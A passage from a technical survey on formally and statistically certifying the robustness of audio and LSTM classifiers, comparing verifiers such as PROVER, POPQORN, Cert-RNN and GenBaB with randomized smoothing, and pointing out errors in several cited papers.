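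$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \lambda_k L_k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{4} \lambda_k = 1.$$

Any such average is sound. Each candidate satisfies $L_k \le p$. Multiplying by a non-negative weight $\lambda_k$ preserves the inequality, and adding the five gives $L \le p \sum_k \lambda_k = p$. The argument for upper planes is the same with the inequalities reversed.

The weights must be nonnegative as well as add up to one. For example, 2 and −1 add up to one, but if $L_0$ is 0.1 below the product at some point and $L_1$ is 0.5 below it, then $2L_0 - L_1$ is 0.3 above it and is not a lower bound. PROVER ensures that the weights are positive and add up to one by passing five unrestricted numbers through softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides each result by their sum.

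The verifier searches for good weights by ordinary gradient descent. For one wrong label $i$, it computes the lower bound on $z_t - z_i$ with the current weights, differentiates that bound with respect to the weights, and adjusts them to raise it. It repeats this up to 100 times, stopping as soon as the bound is positive. Then it starts again for the next wrong label, because different labels may need different planes. An attack also follows gradients, but it changes the waveform, while this search changes only the proof. If the search gets stuck at poor weights, the verifier returns "unknown". It can't return a false certificate, because the bound is sound for every setting of the weights it tries.

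### A single cell, start to finish

Ryou and colleagues illustrate all this on a cell with two units, one input $x$ in [−1.2, 1.2] and no earlier memory. Within each unit all the gates share one linear combination, $v_1 = x$ for the first unit and $v_2 = 0.5x + 1$ for the second. For both units,

$$c_j = \sigma(v_j)\tanh(v_j), \qquad h_j = \sigma(v_j)\tanh(c_j).$$

The correct label is the second, so the verifier has to prove $h_2 - h_1 > 0$. This is true because the smallest difference is about 0.10, at $x = 1.2$.

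With a single plane per bound, as in PROVER (LP), the relevant bounds are

$$h_2 \ge 0.04v_2 + 0.46c_2 + 0.01, \qquad h_1 \le -0.09v_1 + 0.66c_1 + 0.14,$$

$$c_2 \ge 0.34v_2 + 0.09, \qquad c_1 \le 0.34v_1 + 0.25.$$

Backsubstitution substitutes the second line into the first and then replaces $v_1$ and $v_2$ with their formulas in $x$. The result is roughly $-0.036x - 0.057$, which is lowest at $x = 1.2$. Ryou and colleagues report a minimum of −0.11, while the printed coefficients, which are rounded to two decimals, give −0.10. The proof fails with either value, even though the property holds.

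The published example contains two errors. One intermediate line has a constant of −0.10 that should be about −0.25. With the printed constant, the bound would be positive and the example would need no refinement. The paper also gives the range of $c_2$ as [−0.79, 0.62], but $c_2$ reaches 0.77, and the lower plane for $h_2$ is not sound at $c_2 = -0.79$. That plane is sound for $c_2$ between 0.22 and 0.79, which covers every value that occurs, so the planes are still valid.

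The five candidates for the lower bound on $h_2$ comprise only two distinct planes. Three are the plane above, and two are $0.13v_2 + 0.63c_2 - 0.17$. Gradient descent gives the first plane a total weight of 0.31 and the second 0.69, so the weighted average is $0.10v_2 + 0.58c_2 - 0.11$. Evaluating all of these planes at both ends of the input range shows what the search does.

| | At $x = -1.2$ | At $x = 1.2$ |
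|---|---|---|
| True $h_2$ | 0.134 | 0.537 |
| Plane with the least volume | 0.131 | 0.427 |
| Alternative plane | 0.025 | 0.521 |
| Learned mixture | 0.058 | 0.492 |

The least-volume plane is nearly exact at $x = -1.2$, where the true margin is large, but 0.11 too low at $x = 1.2$, where the margin is smallest. The mixture trades accuracy at $x = -1.2$ for accuracy at $x = 1.2$.

Changing only this plane, with the other three bounds as before, raises the minimum to about −0.09, which is still too low for a certificate. The rest of the improvement has to come from new mixtures for the other products, which the paper doesn't include. With all of them in place, the bound is 0.01, and the verifier issues the certificate.

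| Method | Lower bound on $h_2 - h_1$ |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.30 |
| One plane per bound | −0.11 |
| Learned mixtures | 0.01 |
| True minimum | 0.10 |

The last gap is only 0.01, but the search stops at the first positive value, so a larger gap may be possible.

### POPQORN and Cert-RNN

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) enclosed LSTM products between planes before PROVER did. Their paper, *POPQORN*, presented what they describe as the first robustness guarantees for recurrent networks, and their verifier also propagates linear bounds from the scores back to the input. It finds each plane by running gradient descent on a separate optimization problem, which is slow. For an LSTM that read each image in 14 frames, computing bounds for 1,000 images took a day on a server with 16 graphics processors. Ryou and colleagues add that the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best plane. PROVER finds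 each plane by solving one small linear program and computing a few roots, and it applies gradient descent only to the final margin.

POPQORN's published test compares separate intervals, checking whether the lower limit of the correct score is at least the upper limit of every other score. DeepPoly instead directly bounds the difference between the correct score and each other score. Some of PROVER's advantage may come from this rather than from its planes.

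To compare PROVER directly with POPQORN, Ryou and colleagues trained a 32-unit LSTM on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They cut each image into seven slices of 112 pixels, which the network reads as frames. They let one slice change at a time and searched for the largest change each verifier could certify. Both variants of PROVER certified larger changes than POPQORN on every slice. The times below are for the first slice, the hardest, whose uncertainty passes through all seven frames.

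| Verifier | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| PROVER (LP) | 65 |
| PROVER (OPT) | 348 |
| POPQORN | 2,160 |

The comparison covers only ten images because POPQORN is so slow. Ten images are weak evidence about precision, but they should be enough to show a difference in running time as large as 33-fold.

Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN*, took a different route in 2021 and replaced linear bounds by zonotopes. A zonotope writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms,

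$$z = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\epsilon_1 + \dots + \alpha_N\epsilon_N, \qquad -1 \le \epsilon_i \le 1.$$

If two quantities contain the same noise term, it can cancel when the network subtracts them. Linear steps are exact, as in DeepPoly. For a product, Cert-RNN encloses the surface between two parallel planes and turns half the distance between them into a new noise term. PROVER's upper and lower planes can have different slopes, so they can follow a surface more closely. However, restricting the planes to be parallel let Du and colleagues work out formulas for them, with nine cases for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ and three for $\sigma(x)\,y$.

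Bounding the product of the sigmoid and the tanh as a single expression is worth the extra computation. Bounding the sigmoid, the tanh and their product one after another adds a noise term at each step, and on a seven-frame LSTM this reduced the largest certified change from 0.0056 to 0.0031.

The next table gives Du and colleagues' averages for 32-unit LSTMs on handwritten digits. The bound is the largest certified change to the weakest single frame, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

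| Frames | POPQORN | Cert-RNN | Cert-RNN's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 18 times |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 18 times |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 19 times |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 17 times |

Cert-RNN is much faster than POPQORN throughout, but its gain in precision shrinks from 23% with one frame to 4% with seven. Du and colleagues attribute their better bounds to POPQORN's use of interval arithmetic, which loses the relations between quantities. This does not match how the POPQORN paper describes the method, and the better bounds probably come from the planes. The test printed in the Cert-RNN paper also compares separate score ranges, although Cert-RNN's shared noise terms would let it bound the difference between scores. Du and colleagues tested Cert-RNN on digits, film reviews, toxic comments and malicious web addresses, but not on audio. They compared Cert-RNN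 only with POPQORN, so its precision relative to PROVER is unknown.

### More frames, weaker bounds

All these verifiers lose precision as sequences get longer. Ryou and colleagues measured this by varying the network and letting every pixel of an MNIST image change by up to 0.01. They used 100 correctly classified images for each network.

| Frames | Units per layer | LSTM layers | Certified by OPT | Certified by LP | Seconds, OPT |
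|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 91% | 89% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 92% | 73% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 95% | 65% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 63% | 56% | 32.1 |

Adding units does not reduce the number of certificates. Adding layers reduces it sharply for PROVER (LP) but not for PROVER (OPT), possibly because extra layers also give PROVER (OPT) more weights to tune. With three more frames, both variants lose about a third of their certificates, and tuning recovers little of that loss.

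A drop like this could mean that LSTMs with more frames really are more fragile. Du and colleagues draw roughly that conclusion from their table, writing that LSTMs with fewer layers (by which they mean frames) are more robust. Ko and colleagues compare the certified bounds with the smallest changes that produced a successful attack, and their figures suggest otherwise. The figures are averages for LSTMs with 32 units, with changes allowed to every pixel.

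| Frames | Largest certified change | Smallest change found by attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

Loose bounds explain the pattern better than fragile networks do. The attack needed larger changes on the longer networks, and it should have needed smaller ones if those networks were more fragile. The gap between the two columns grows from a factor of 13 to a factor of 32. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the attack may work less well on longer sequences.

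The same effect makes per-frame certificates unreliable for finding which part of an input matters most. Ko and colleagues certified each point of a pen stroke separately, found larger bounds for later points, and concluded that later points have less influence on the shape of the digit. Du and colleagues ranked the words of toxic comments by their bounds. In one of their examples, "stupid" has the smallest bound, 0.0178, but the harmless opening word "this" has 0.0183, and the last word, "page", has 0.0564. Ryou and colleagues also saw bounds grow with position on image slices, and they attribute this to verifier errors that build up from early frames. For a spoken command, a small certified bound on the opening consonant may therefore reflect its position more than its importance.

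All these sequences are short compared with typical audio inputs. The 98-frame spectrogram described earlier is 14 times as long as the sequences in PROVER's hardest image benchmark.

### Branch-and-bound

When one pair of planes is too loose, a verifier can split the range of an uncertain quantity inside the network, just as it can split the range of a filter's strength. In the plain product above, halving the range of $x$ halves $r_x$ and therefore the error $r_x r_y$. Splitting repeatedly is called branch-and-bound. It has long been a standard tool for ReLU networks, where zero is the only sensible place to split.

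Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended branch-and-bound to sigmoids, products and other smooth functions in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Their method, GenBaB, is part of αβ-CROWN, one of the verifiers that Duong and colleagues ran on filtered speech.

A smooth function has no obvious place to cut, so GenBaB computes good cutting points in advance and stores them in a table. For each possible range, it chooses the point that leaves the least space between the upper and lower bounds of the two parts. For LSTMs this took 761 seconds, once per model. GenBaB also has to choose which quantity to cut. Trying every option in full would take too long, so it estimates the benefit of each cut using linear bounds on that quantity in terms of the input, which it saved during its first attempt at the proof.

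Shi and colleagues tested it on PROVER's seven-frame MNIST network and on two LSTMs of their own that read small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset as four patches each. The table gives the number of images verified out of 100.

| Verifier | PROVER's digit LSTM | Photo LSTM, 32 units | Photo LSTM, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVER | 63 | 8 | 3 |
| αβ-CROWN without branching | 82 | 16 | 9 |
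| GenBaB | 84 | 20 | 14 |
| Images no attack broke | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The digit column answers part of the question about frames. PROVER left 35 images undecided that no attack could break, and at least 21 of them are robust, so its 63% result was largely due to loose bounds.

Branching contributed little to this improvement. αβ-CROWN found 19 of the 21 additional proofs before it split anything, and splitting added the other two within a limit of 300 seconds per image. αβ-CROWN also tunes its linear bounds to the property being verified, so this result supports PROVER's central idea even though αβ-CROWN outperforms PROVER. Branching may have helped so little because, with hundreds of products spread over seven frames, each split corrects only a small part of the error. It contributed more on the photo networks. The figures there are low partly because Shi and colleagues had removed every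 image that a basic verifier could already prove or an attack could break.

Shi and colleagues did not test audio. They used only the digit network from PROVER's experiments because, they said, PROVER verifies more than 90% of instances on the others. That is true of the other image networks in the table above but not of the speech classifiers, where PROVER (OPT) fell to 46% at one setting. A stronger verifier would have the most to add on the speech classifiers. GenBaB accepts any computation made of functions it can bound. The functions in its experiments include the square but not the logarithm, so running it from the waveform onwards would probably require adding the logarithm bounds.

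They also name LSTM verifiers by Mohammadinejad and colleagues (2021) and by Paulsen and Wang (2022), but could not obtain the code for these or for Cert-RNN. Of the later papers discussed here, only the one by Lin and colleagues tests its bounds on audio.

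## What has been certified in experiments

*Certifying Neural Network Audio Classifiers*, a manuscript that predates the PROVER paper, reported 95% more certified inputs than with interval bounds on Speech Commands at −90 dB. This is a relative increase, not the share of inputs certified. For example, if interval bounds certified 40 of 100 recordings, a verifier that certified 95% more would certify 78.

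The phrase could also mean 95 percentage points, but this is unlikely because intervals would then have proved at most 5% of the recordings and the new verifier at least 95%. PROVER later reached only 46% on the same dataset, with a perturbation less than a third as large. A relative gain of 95% is also consistent with the front-end comparison that Ryou and colleagues ran on spoken digits, where linear bounds produced 41% more certificates than intervals at −90 dB and 250% more at −80 dB. Without the share that intervals proved, the 95% figure doesn't show how many commands have been certified, but PROVER's own results do.

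### PROVER on digits and commands

Ryou and colleagues certified classifiers for two speech datasets, Speech Commands and the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, which contains digits read by six speakers. Both classifiers pass the front end's features through a ReLU layer and then two LSTM layers.

| | Spoken digits | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10 | 35 |
| Sampling rate | 8 kHz | 16 kHz, reduced to 8 kHz |
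| Frame length | 256 samples (32 ms) | 1,024 samples (128 ms) |
| Mel bands | 10 | 10 |
| Units in the ReLU layer | 40 | 50 |
| Units in each LSTM layer | 32 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 83.6% | 80% |

These networks are small, and the second gets one command in five wrong even on unperturbed audio. Their front ends also discard a lot of information. A digit has 14.7 frames on average, so its feature table holds about 147 numbers. If the command classifier's frames don't overlap, a one-second command has seven whole frames and 70 numbers, compared with 6,272 in Park and colleagues' spectrogram. A 128-millisecond frame can contain the whole "t" of "stop" and part of the vowel after it. Sampling at 8 kHz removes everything above 4,000 Hz, where "s" has much of its energy. Short sequences are far easier to verify, but these settings probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

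Each certified share is the fraction certified out of 100 recordings that the classifier labels correctly. Multiplying this share by the classifier's accuracy gives the approximate share of all recordings that are both correctly labelled and certified.

| Dataset | Level | Variant | Certified, of correctly classified | Certified, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | −90 dB | LP | 86% | 72% |
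| Digits | −80 dB | LP | 70% | 59% |
| Commands | −110 dB | OPT | 75% | 60% |
| Commands | −100 dB | OPT | 46% | 37% |

PROVER (OPT), which tunes its LSTM bounds for each recording, certified more recordings than PROVER (LP) on both datasets, and more than twice as many for digits at −70 dB. Tuning also helped with images, raising the share certified for a four-frame, two-layer network from 39% to 89% under pixel changes of up to 0.013.

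With only 100 recordings, chance can move a share by almost ten percentage points either way, so the 37% in the last row could plausibly be anything from 29% to 45%. If 37% is the true share, then out of 100 commands at −100 dB, the classifier gets 20 wrong, PROVER certifies 37, and the other 43 are classified correctly but not certified. Attacking the same recordings would narrow down how many of the 43 are actually vulnerable, as it did when Shi and colleagues retested PROVER's image network.

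### Why the commands are harder

PROVER certifies a smaller share of commands at −100 dB than of digits at −80 dB, even though the allowed change to a command is only a tenth as large. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels, since a command needs 34 proven inequalities and a digit only nine. If each inequality independently had a 97.7% chance of being proven, all nine would be proven for 81% of recordings, but all 34 for only 45%. In practice, the same loosely bounded features make many inequalities harder to prove at once, so the number of labels probably explains less of the gap than this calculation suggests.

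The long frames may also contribute. The Fourier sum of a well-chosen perturbation grows in proportion to the frame's length, while that of background hiss grows only with the square root of the length. Going from 256 to 1,024 samples therefore doubles the level of hiss that a perturbation can cancel, from about $12\varepsilon$ to about $24\varepsilon$. At −100 dB, a perturbation can then cancel any hiss more than 72 dB below the recording's peak. But each mel filter also pools about four times as many frequencies, which makes a band's lower limit less likely to reach zero. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

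If the box of allowed changes surrounds a recording downsampled to 8 kHz, the certificate doesn't carry over unchanged to the 16 kHz original, because the downsampling filter can amplify a perturbation. The filter can multiply the perturbation's largest value by at most the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For a simple eleven-point low-pass filter with weights of 0.5 at the center and 0.318, −0.106 and 0.064 on each side, with zeros between the side weights, that sum is 1.48. If both recordings have the same peak, a certificate at −100 dB for the downsampled one would then guarantee the label only for changes of up to about −103 dB in the original.

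### Running times and an earlier version

Ryou and colleagues give the running times for speech only in plots. These show that PROVER (OPT) slows down as the perturbation grows, because the search needs more steps before the bound turns positive. A digit of average length involves about 2,800 LSTM products, each with ten weights to tune, five for the lower plane and five for the upper. The search can take up to 100 steps for each wrong label, or up to 900 for a digit and 3,400 for a command.

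The commands dataset took longer to certify than the others, which the paper attributes to its larger set of labels. But the command network also has more units per layer, and the team ran it on an Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card instead of a Tesla V100, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

The first version of *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* reports a different digit experiment that is easy to confuse with the one above. It used recordings from four speakers, with 200 recordings in the test set. The classifier had the same architecture and front end as the one above and reached 92% accuracy. The experiment went up to −60 dB, where PROVER (OPT) certified "20% more" recordings than PROVER (LP). This figure is ambiguous in the same way as the 95% above.

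That version also lacked the small threshold $\delta$ that protects the logarithm from rounding errors. The −60 dB result does not apply to the later classifier with 83.6% accuracy.

### Star sets and the LSTM product

Pal and Johnson, who perturb the features instead of the waveform, extended a tool called Neural Network Verification (NNV) from simple recurrent networks to LSTMs. NNV represents a set of possible values as a star:

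$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m, \qquad C\alpha \le d.$$

Here $c$ is the centre, the $v_i$ are fixed directions, and $C$ and $d$ express linear constraints on the variables $\alpha_i$. If the constraints only keep each $\alpha_i$ between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope, the shape that Cert-RNN uses. Further constraints can cut pieces off, so a star can also be a shape that is not a zonotope, such as a triangle.

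Star-based analysis can be exact for ReLU networks. For example, if a unit's input $\alpha$ ranges over [−1, 1], the verifier splits the star into one part where $\alpha \ge 0$ and the output is $\alpha$, and another where $\alpha \le 0$ and the output is 0. Each part is also a star, but the number of parts can double with every unit.

Pal and Johnson report using exact-star analysis, but on an LSTM the analysis has to approximate somewhere, because splitting can't make stars exact for tanh. For example, if two tanh units receive $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, their outputs $x$ and $y$ lie on the curve $y = 2x/(1+x^2)$. Stars are convex and have flat sides, so no finite union of them equals that curve.

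An LSTM also multiplies uncertain quantities, and the paper's new contribution to the theory is a rule for the product of two stars. The rule multiplies the centres entry by entry to get the new centre $c_1 \odot c_2$, and combines the directions into the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} V_1 & 0 \\ 0 & V_2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The sizes don't match. If each star describes a single number, the new centre has one entry but the new directions have two. A matrix of this form is right for stacking two vectors, but not for multiplying them.

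The nearest reading with matching sizes adds both sets of directions to the product of the centres, and it is unsound. Take $1 + a$ and $1 + b$, with $a$ and $b$ anywhere in [−1, 1]. The rule gives $1 + a + b$, which lies in [−1, 3]. The true product is

$$(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab,$$

which lies in [0, 4]. The rule leaves out the cross term $ab$ and so misses every value above 3.

The linear terms are wrong too. If the factors deviate from their centres by $d_1$ and $d_2$, then

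$$(c_1 + d_1)(c_2 + d_2) = c_1 c_2 + c_2 d_1 + c_1 d_2 + d_1 d_2.$$

Each deviation should be multiplied by the other factor's centre. This matters for an LSTM's memory, which can exceed 1. If a unit's memory is exactly 3 and its forget gate lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their product lies between 1.2 and 1.8, but the rule puts it between 1.4 and 1.6. There is no cross term here because the memory is known exactly.

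If both factors lie between −1 and 1, as they do when the output gate multiplies a tanh, the interval for any single product is wide enough, but the rule can still get the relation between two products wrong. Suppose two units share the gate value $0.5 + d$, with $d$ in [−0.1, 0.1], and their tanh values are exactly 0.5 and −0.5. The difference between the two products is $0.5 + d$, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The rule turns the products into $0.25 + d$ and $-0.25 + d$, so their difference becomes exactly 0.5, and a later layer that uses it gets a false bound.

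A simple sound rule keeps the correct linear terms and replaces the cross term $ab$ with a new variable $\gamma$. In the first example, the product becomes $1 + a + b + \gamma$ with $\gamma$ in [−1, 1], which gives the range [−2, 4]. Stars can tighten this range because they accept constraints. Neither factor can be negative, so $(1+a)(1+b) \ge 0$ and therefore $ab \ge -1 - a - b$. Adding the constraint $\gamma \ge -1 - a - b$ shrinks the range to exactly [0, 4].

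The code used in the experiments may apply a logically sound rule of this kind. If it follows the printed definition instead, passing the test does not certify a recording. The results below therefore count recordings that passed, and it is unknown how many of them have a valid proof.

### White, pink and brown noise

In their first experiment, Pal and Johnson trained an LSTM to distinguish white, pink and brown noise. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, pink noise has less power at high frequencies, and brown noise has less still. They generated 1,000 half-second clips of each type and reduced each clip to two features that change over time, the centroid of the mel spectrum (its energy-weighted average frequency) and the spectrum's slope. The three types differ in exactly these respects, and the classifier reached 100% accuracy.

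The next test used 100 clips of each type, with the perturbation set at 50 to 90% of the mean. Perturbing both features gave exactly the same results as perturbing only the first, so the table has only two columns.

| Perturbation | Passed, one time step changed | Passed, all time steps changed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 80.3% |
| 60% | 96% | 71.7% |
| 70% | 94% | 25.7% |
| 80% | 85.3% | 12.3% |
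| 90% | 63.3% | 8.3% |

Pal and Johnson suggest that the first feature dominates the decision. The units alone could explain this. A centroid in hertz runs into the thousands, while a slope in energy per hertz is tiny, so a network that receives both without rescaling may hardly react to the slope.

The low shares at the bottom of the table do not necessarily indicate a bad classifier either. If the first feature is the centroid, a 50% change is very large. Removing the upper half of the frequencies from a flat spectrum halves its centroid, and the resulting clip is no longer white noise. A perturbation set this wide may contain sounds that should get a different label, and an accurate classifier would then fail the test.

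### Nine speakers, two vowels

The second dataset contains 640 recordings of nine men who each pronounce two Japanese vowels in succession. Each recording has 7 to 29 time steps, with 12 coefficients per step from linear prediction, which predicts each sample from the ones before it. The task is speaker recognition. Pal and Johnson call the nine classes vowels, but the classes must be the speakers, because there are only two vowels and every recording contains both.

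The experiments used two networks, trained on 270 of the recordings and tested on the other 370. A plain LSTM reached 93.51% accuracy, and an LSTM with convolutional layers in front reached 96.49%. When the perturbation affected a single time step, the plain LSTM passed on every recording at every level, and the convolutional one passed on about 97%. The next table gives the shares of recordings that passed when all time steps could change.

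| Perturbation | LSTM, first feature | LSTM, all features | Convolutional, first feature | Convolutional, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68.2% | 74.9% | 49.1% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 60.4% | 50.3% | 40.8% | 43.6% |
| 70% | 50.3% | 27.2% | 34.7% | 18.8% |
| 80% | 43.9% | 13.0% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 39.0% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 0% |

In the first row, more recordings passed when all 12 features could vary than when only one could, 259 compared with 236 for the plain LSTM and 228 compared with 170 for the convolutional network. This is odd because letting all 12 vary should be harder. An exact analysis would never produce this result if the larger perturbation set contained the smaller one.

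Perhaps the sets aren't nested. The radius is a percentage of "the mean ($\mu$) value", but the paper doesn't specify what the mean is taken over. Suppose the first feature averages 1.0 in some recording and all 12 features together average 0.2. If each test uses the mean of the features it changes, a 50% perturbation moves the first feature by up to 0.5 when it varies alone, but by only 0.1 when all of them vary. The first row would then be possible, but we would learn little about which features matter by comparing its columns. If the radii are the same in both tests, the analysis isn't exact, and the faulty product rule is an obvious possible cause.

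The number of recordings is also unclear. Pal and Johnson say they used all correctly classified test recordings, which at the stated accuracies would be 346 for the plain LSTM and 357 for the convolutional network. But the published percentages for both networks correspond to whole numbers of recordings out of 346, so Pal and Johnson may have reused the plain LSTM's recordings for the convolutional network. This would help explain why nine to eleven recordings fail the convolutional network's single-step tests at every level. That network mislabels 13 of the 370 test recordings without any perturbation, and some of those could be among the failures.

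Like POPQORN's test, this test compares separate score ranges, so it can reject a robust recording even when the limits are right. The paper still treats a failed test as a lack of robustness. It also calls the share of recordings that passed an indicator of "global robustness", but it defines a global property as one that must hold for every possible input, and these tests cover only the neighbourhoods of a few hundred recordings.

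The running times are surprisingly short. On a Windows computer with 16 GB of memory, each test took about 0.3 seconds for the noise clips, about one second for the plain LSTM and four to five and a half seconds for the convolutional network. If these are totals over all recordings, as the paper states, verification took about a millisecond per noise clip and three per vowel recording. PROVER (OPT) took 14.5 seconds for an image cut into four frames. Pal and Johnson don't give the number of LSTM units, so the times can't be compared directly, but exact methods are usually slower than approximate ones, and these figures would make the exact method thousands of times faster.

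The times also show no clear relation to the size of the perturbation. Pal and Johnson call the pattern for the vowel data peculiar and leave it for later work. For both vowel networks, the first entry is the slowest, so the software's start-up time may explain part of the pattern.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A purely convolutional classifier should be easier to verify than an LSTM. It usually consists of convolutions and ReLU operations, which DeepPoly can already bound, with no products of uncertain quantities and no memory to carry from frame to frame. PROVER's front-end formulas don't depend on what comes after them, so a verifier could use them with a convolutional network like Park and colleagues'. Ryou and colleagues used the formulas only with LSTMs, and Duong and colleagues' keyword classifiers had no front end to bound.

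Two older verifiers for recurrent networks work differently from those above. Pal and Johnson describe RNSVerify, which unrolls a recurrent network into one long feedforward network and passes it to an exact optimisation program. RNSVerify works only for ReLU networks, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of frames. RnnVerify avoids unrolling by searching for an invariant, a bound that stays true from each frame to the next.

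The forget gate fixed at 0.9 from the LSTM discussion shows how an invariant works. If each frame adds an error of at most $e$ and the accumulated error is at most $10e$, then after the next frame it is at most

$$0.9 \times 10e + e = 10e.$$

One such check is enough whether there are seven frames or 98, which would suit long recordings. But Ryou and colleagues note that RnnVerify is limited to simple recurrent networks, and in an LSTM the gates themselves are uncertain. They also mention work by Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) on certifying support vector machines, an older type of classifier, for audio.

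None of the experiments described so far certifies an audio transformer. Dettmer and colleagues attacked one, PaSST, but did not certify it. Shi and colleagues certified transformers with linear bounds in 2020, so these methods can handle a transformer's basic operations.

Audio would make the problem large for a transformer, because attention compares every part of the input with every other part and then mixes them according to the results. If each of 98 frames is one part, a single attention unit computes 98 × 98 = 9,604 comparisons. With 64 numbers per frame, these comparisons take about 615,000 products of uncertain quantities, and the mixing takes as many again. An LSTM layer with 32 units computes about 9,400 such products over the same 98 frames.

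An error in a transformer passes through a fixed number of layers no matter how long the recording is, so a verifier would avoid the frame-by-frame loss of precision that limits PROVER on long sequences.

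## Statistical certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can produce a robustness certificate from a large audio network without bounding the network's layers. It runs the network on many noisy copies of a recording, takes a majority vote over the labels, and uses the vote to calculate a distance within which the winning label can't change. This guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not the network itself.

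### From votes to a radius

Let $f$ be the original classifier, front end included, and let $\eta$ be noise that adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sample. The smoothed classifier $g$ assigns to $s$ the label that $f(s+\eta)$ takes most often. If that label has probability $p > 1/2$, then $g$ gives the same label to every waveform $s + \delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2} \;<\; R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

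Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this radius in 2019. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.0025$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.0058.

The proof looks for the least favourable $f$. Adding $\delta$ to the recording moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\|\delta\|_2$. The move does most damage if $f$ gives the winning label on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and a wrong label everywhere beyond it. Even then the winning label keeps the probability

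$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a real network, so the method estimates it. With the settings that Park and colleagues use, certifying one recording takes four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify 10,000 new copies and count how often the candidate occurs.
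3. Convert the count into a lower limit on $p$ with the Clopper–Pearson formula, which gives too high a limit with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the limit exceeds one half, insert it into the formula for $R$. Otherwise, issue no certificate.

The number of copies limits how large the radius can be. If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit on $p$ is $0.001^{1/10000} = 0.99931$, so $R$ is $3.20\sigma$. Using 100,000 copies would raise the maximum radius only to $3.81\sigma$.

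### Differences from abstract interpretation

A verifier like PROVER certifies the classifier $f$ itself, while smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier $g$. A smoothing certificate therefore gives no guarantee for a product that runs $f$ once per recording, because $f$ may mislabel waveforms inside the certified ball. The noisy copies used in the vote hardly ever fall inside that ball. For a one-second clip at 16 kHz, a typical copy lies at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{16000} \approx 126\sigma$ from the original, about 40 times the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify.

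Fischer and colleagues list certificates from abstract interpretation as deterministic and those from smoothing as holding with high confidence. At a failure probability of 0.001 per recording, a test on 5,000 recordings may produce about five false certificates on average. The chance of error comes only from estimating $p$. If the estimate is right, the certificate covers every perturbation in the ball, including any that an attacker chooses.

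Gaussian noise gives a ball, which limits the total energy of the perturbation. PROVER's waveform box limits each sample separately.

Smoothing also takes more computation in daily use. After verification, a device still labels each recording with one run of the network, but a smoothed device must run the network on many altered copies of each recording and take a vote. Fischer and colleagues measured 5 to 7 seconds per photograph for a vote over 1,000 rotated or shifted copies, and transforming the copies took most of that time.

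In return, smoothing scales to larger networks. It needs only the network's outputs, so squares, logarithms and LSTM products do not reduce precision, and silent frames need no special treatment. Fischer and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, a standard large image network that the linear-bound methods for rotations could not yet handle in 2020.

### Volume, transcripts and speakers

Fischer and colleagues extended the theorem from added noise to parameterized transformations, provided that applying the transformation twice adds the parameters. Their supplementary experiments include audio classification. Changing the volume in decibels meets the condition, since a 2 dB change followed by a 3 dB change is a 5 dB change. The classifier then votes on copies with random volume changes instead of added noise, and the radius is in decibels. With a standard deviation of 3 dB and a winning probability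 of 0.99, the certificate covers every volume change of up to about 7 dB in either direction.

Clipping and rounding break the condition, as interpolation does for rotated images. For rotated images, Fischer and colleagues bound the error that interpolation leaves and put a second smoothed classifier, certified against added noise of that size, inside the first. Each rotated copy then needs its own set of noisy copies. For handwritten digits, 200 rotations with 10,000 noisy copies each required two million network runs and took about 22 seconds per image.

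Transcription needs a different adaptation because its output is a whole sentence. If noise leaves each of ten transcribed words unchanged 90% of the time, independently of the others, it leaves the full sentence unchanged only 35% of the time. There may then be no majority sentence, in which case the plain formula gives no certificate. Park and colleagues credit Olivier and Raj's *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) with adapting smoothing to such sequences.

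Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, certify systems that identify a speaker. These systems turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and choose the enrolled speaker whose average embedding is closest. The method averages the embeddings of the noisy copies into $g(s)$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the closest and second-closest speakers' averages, the radius is

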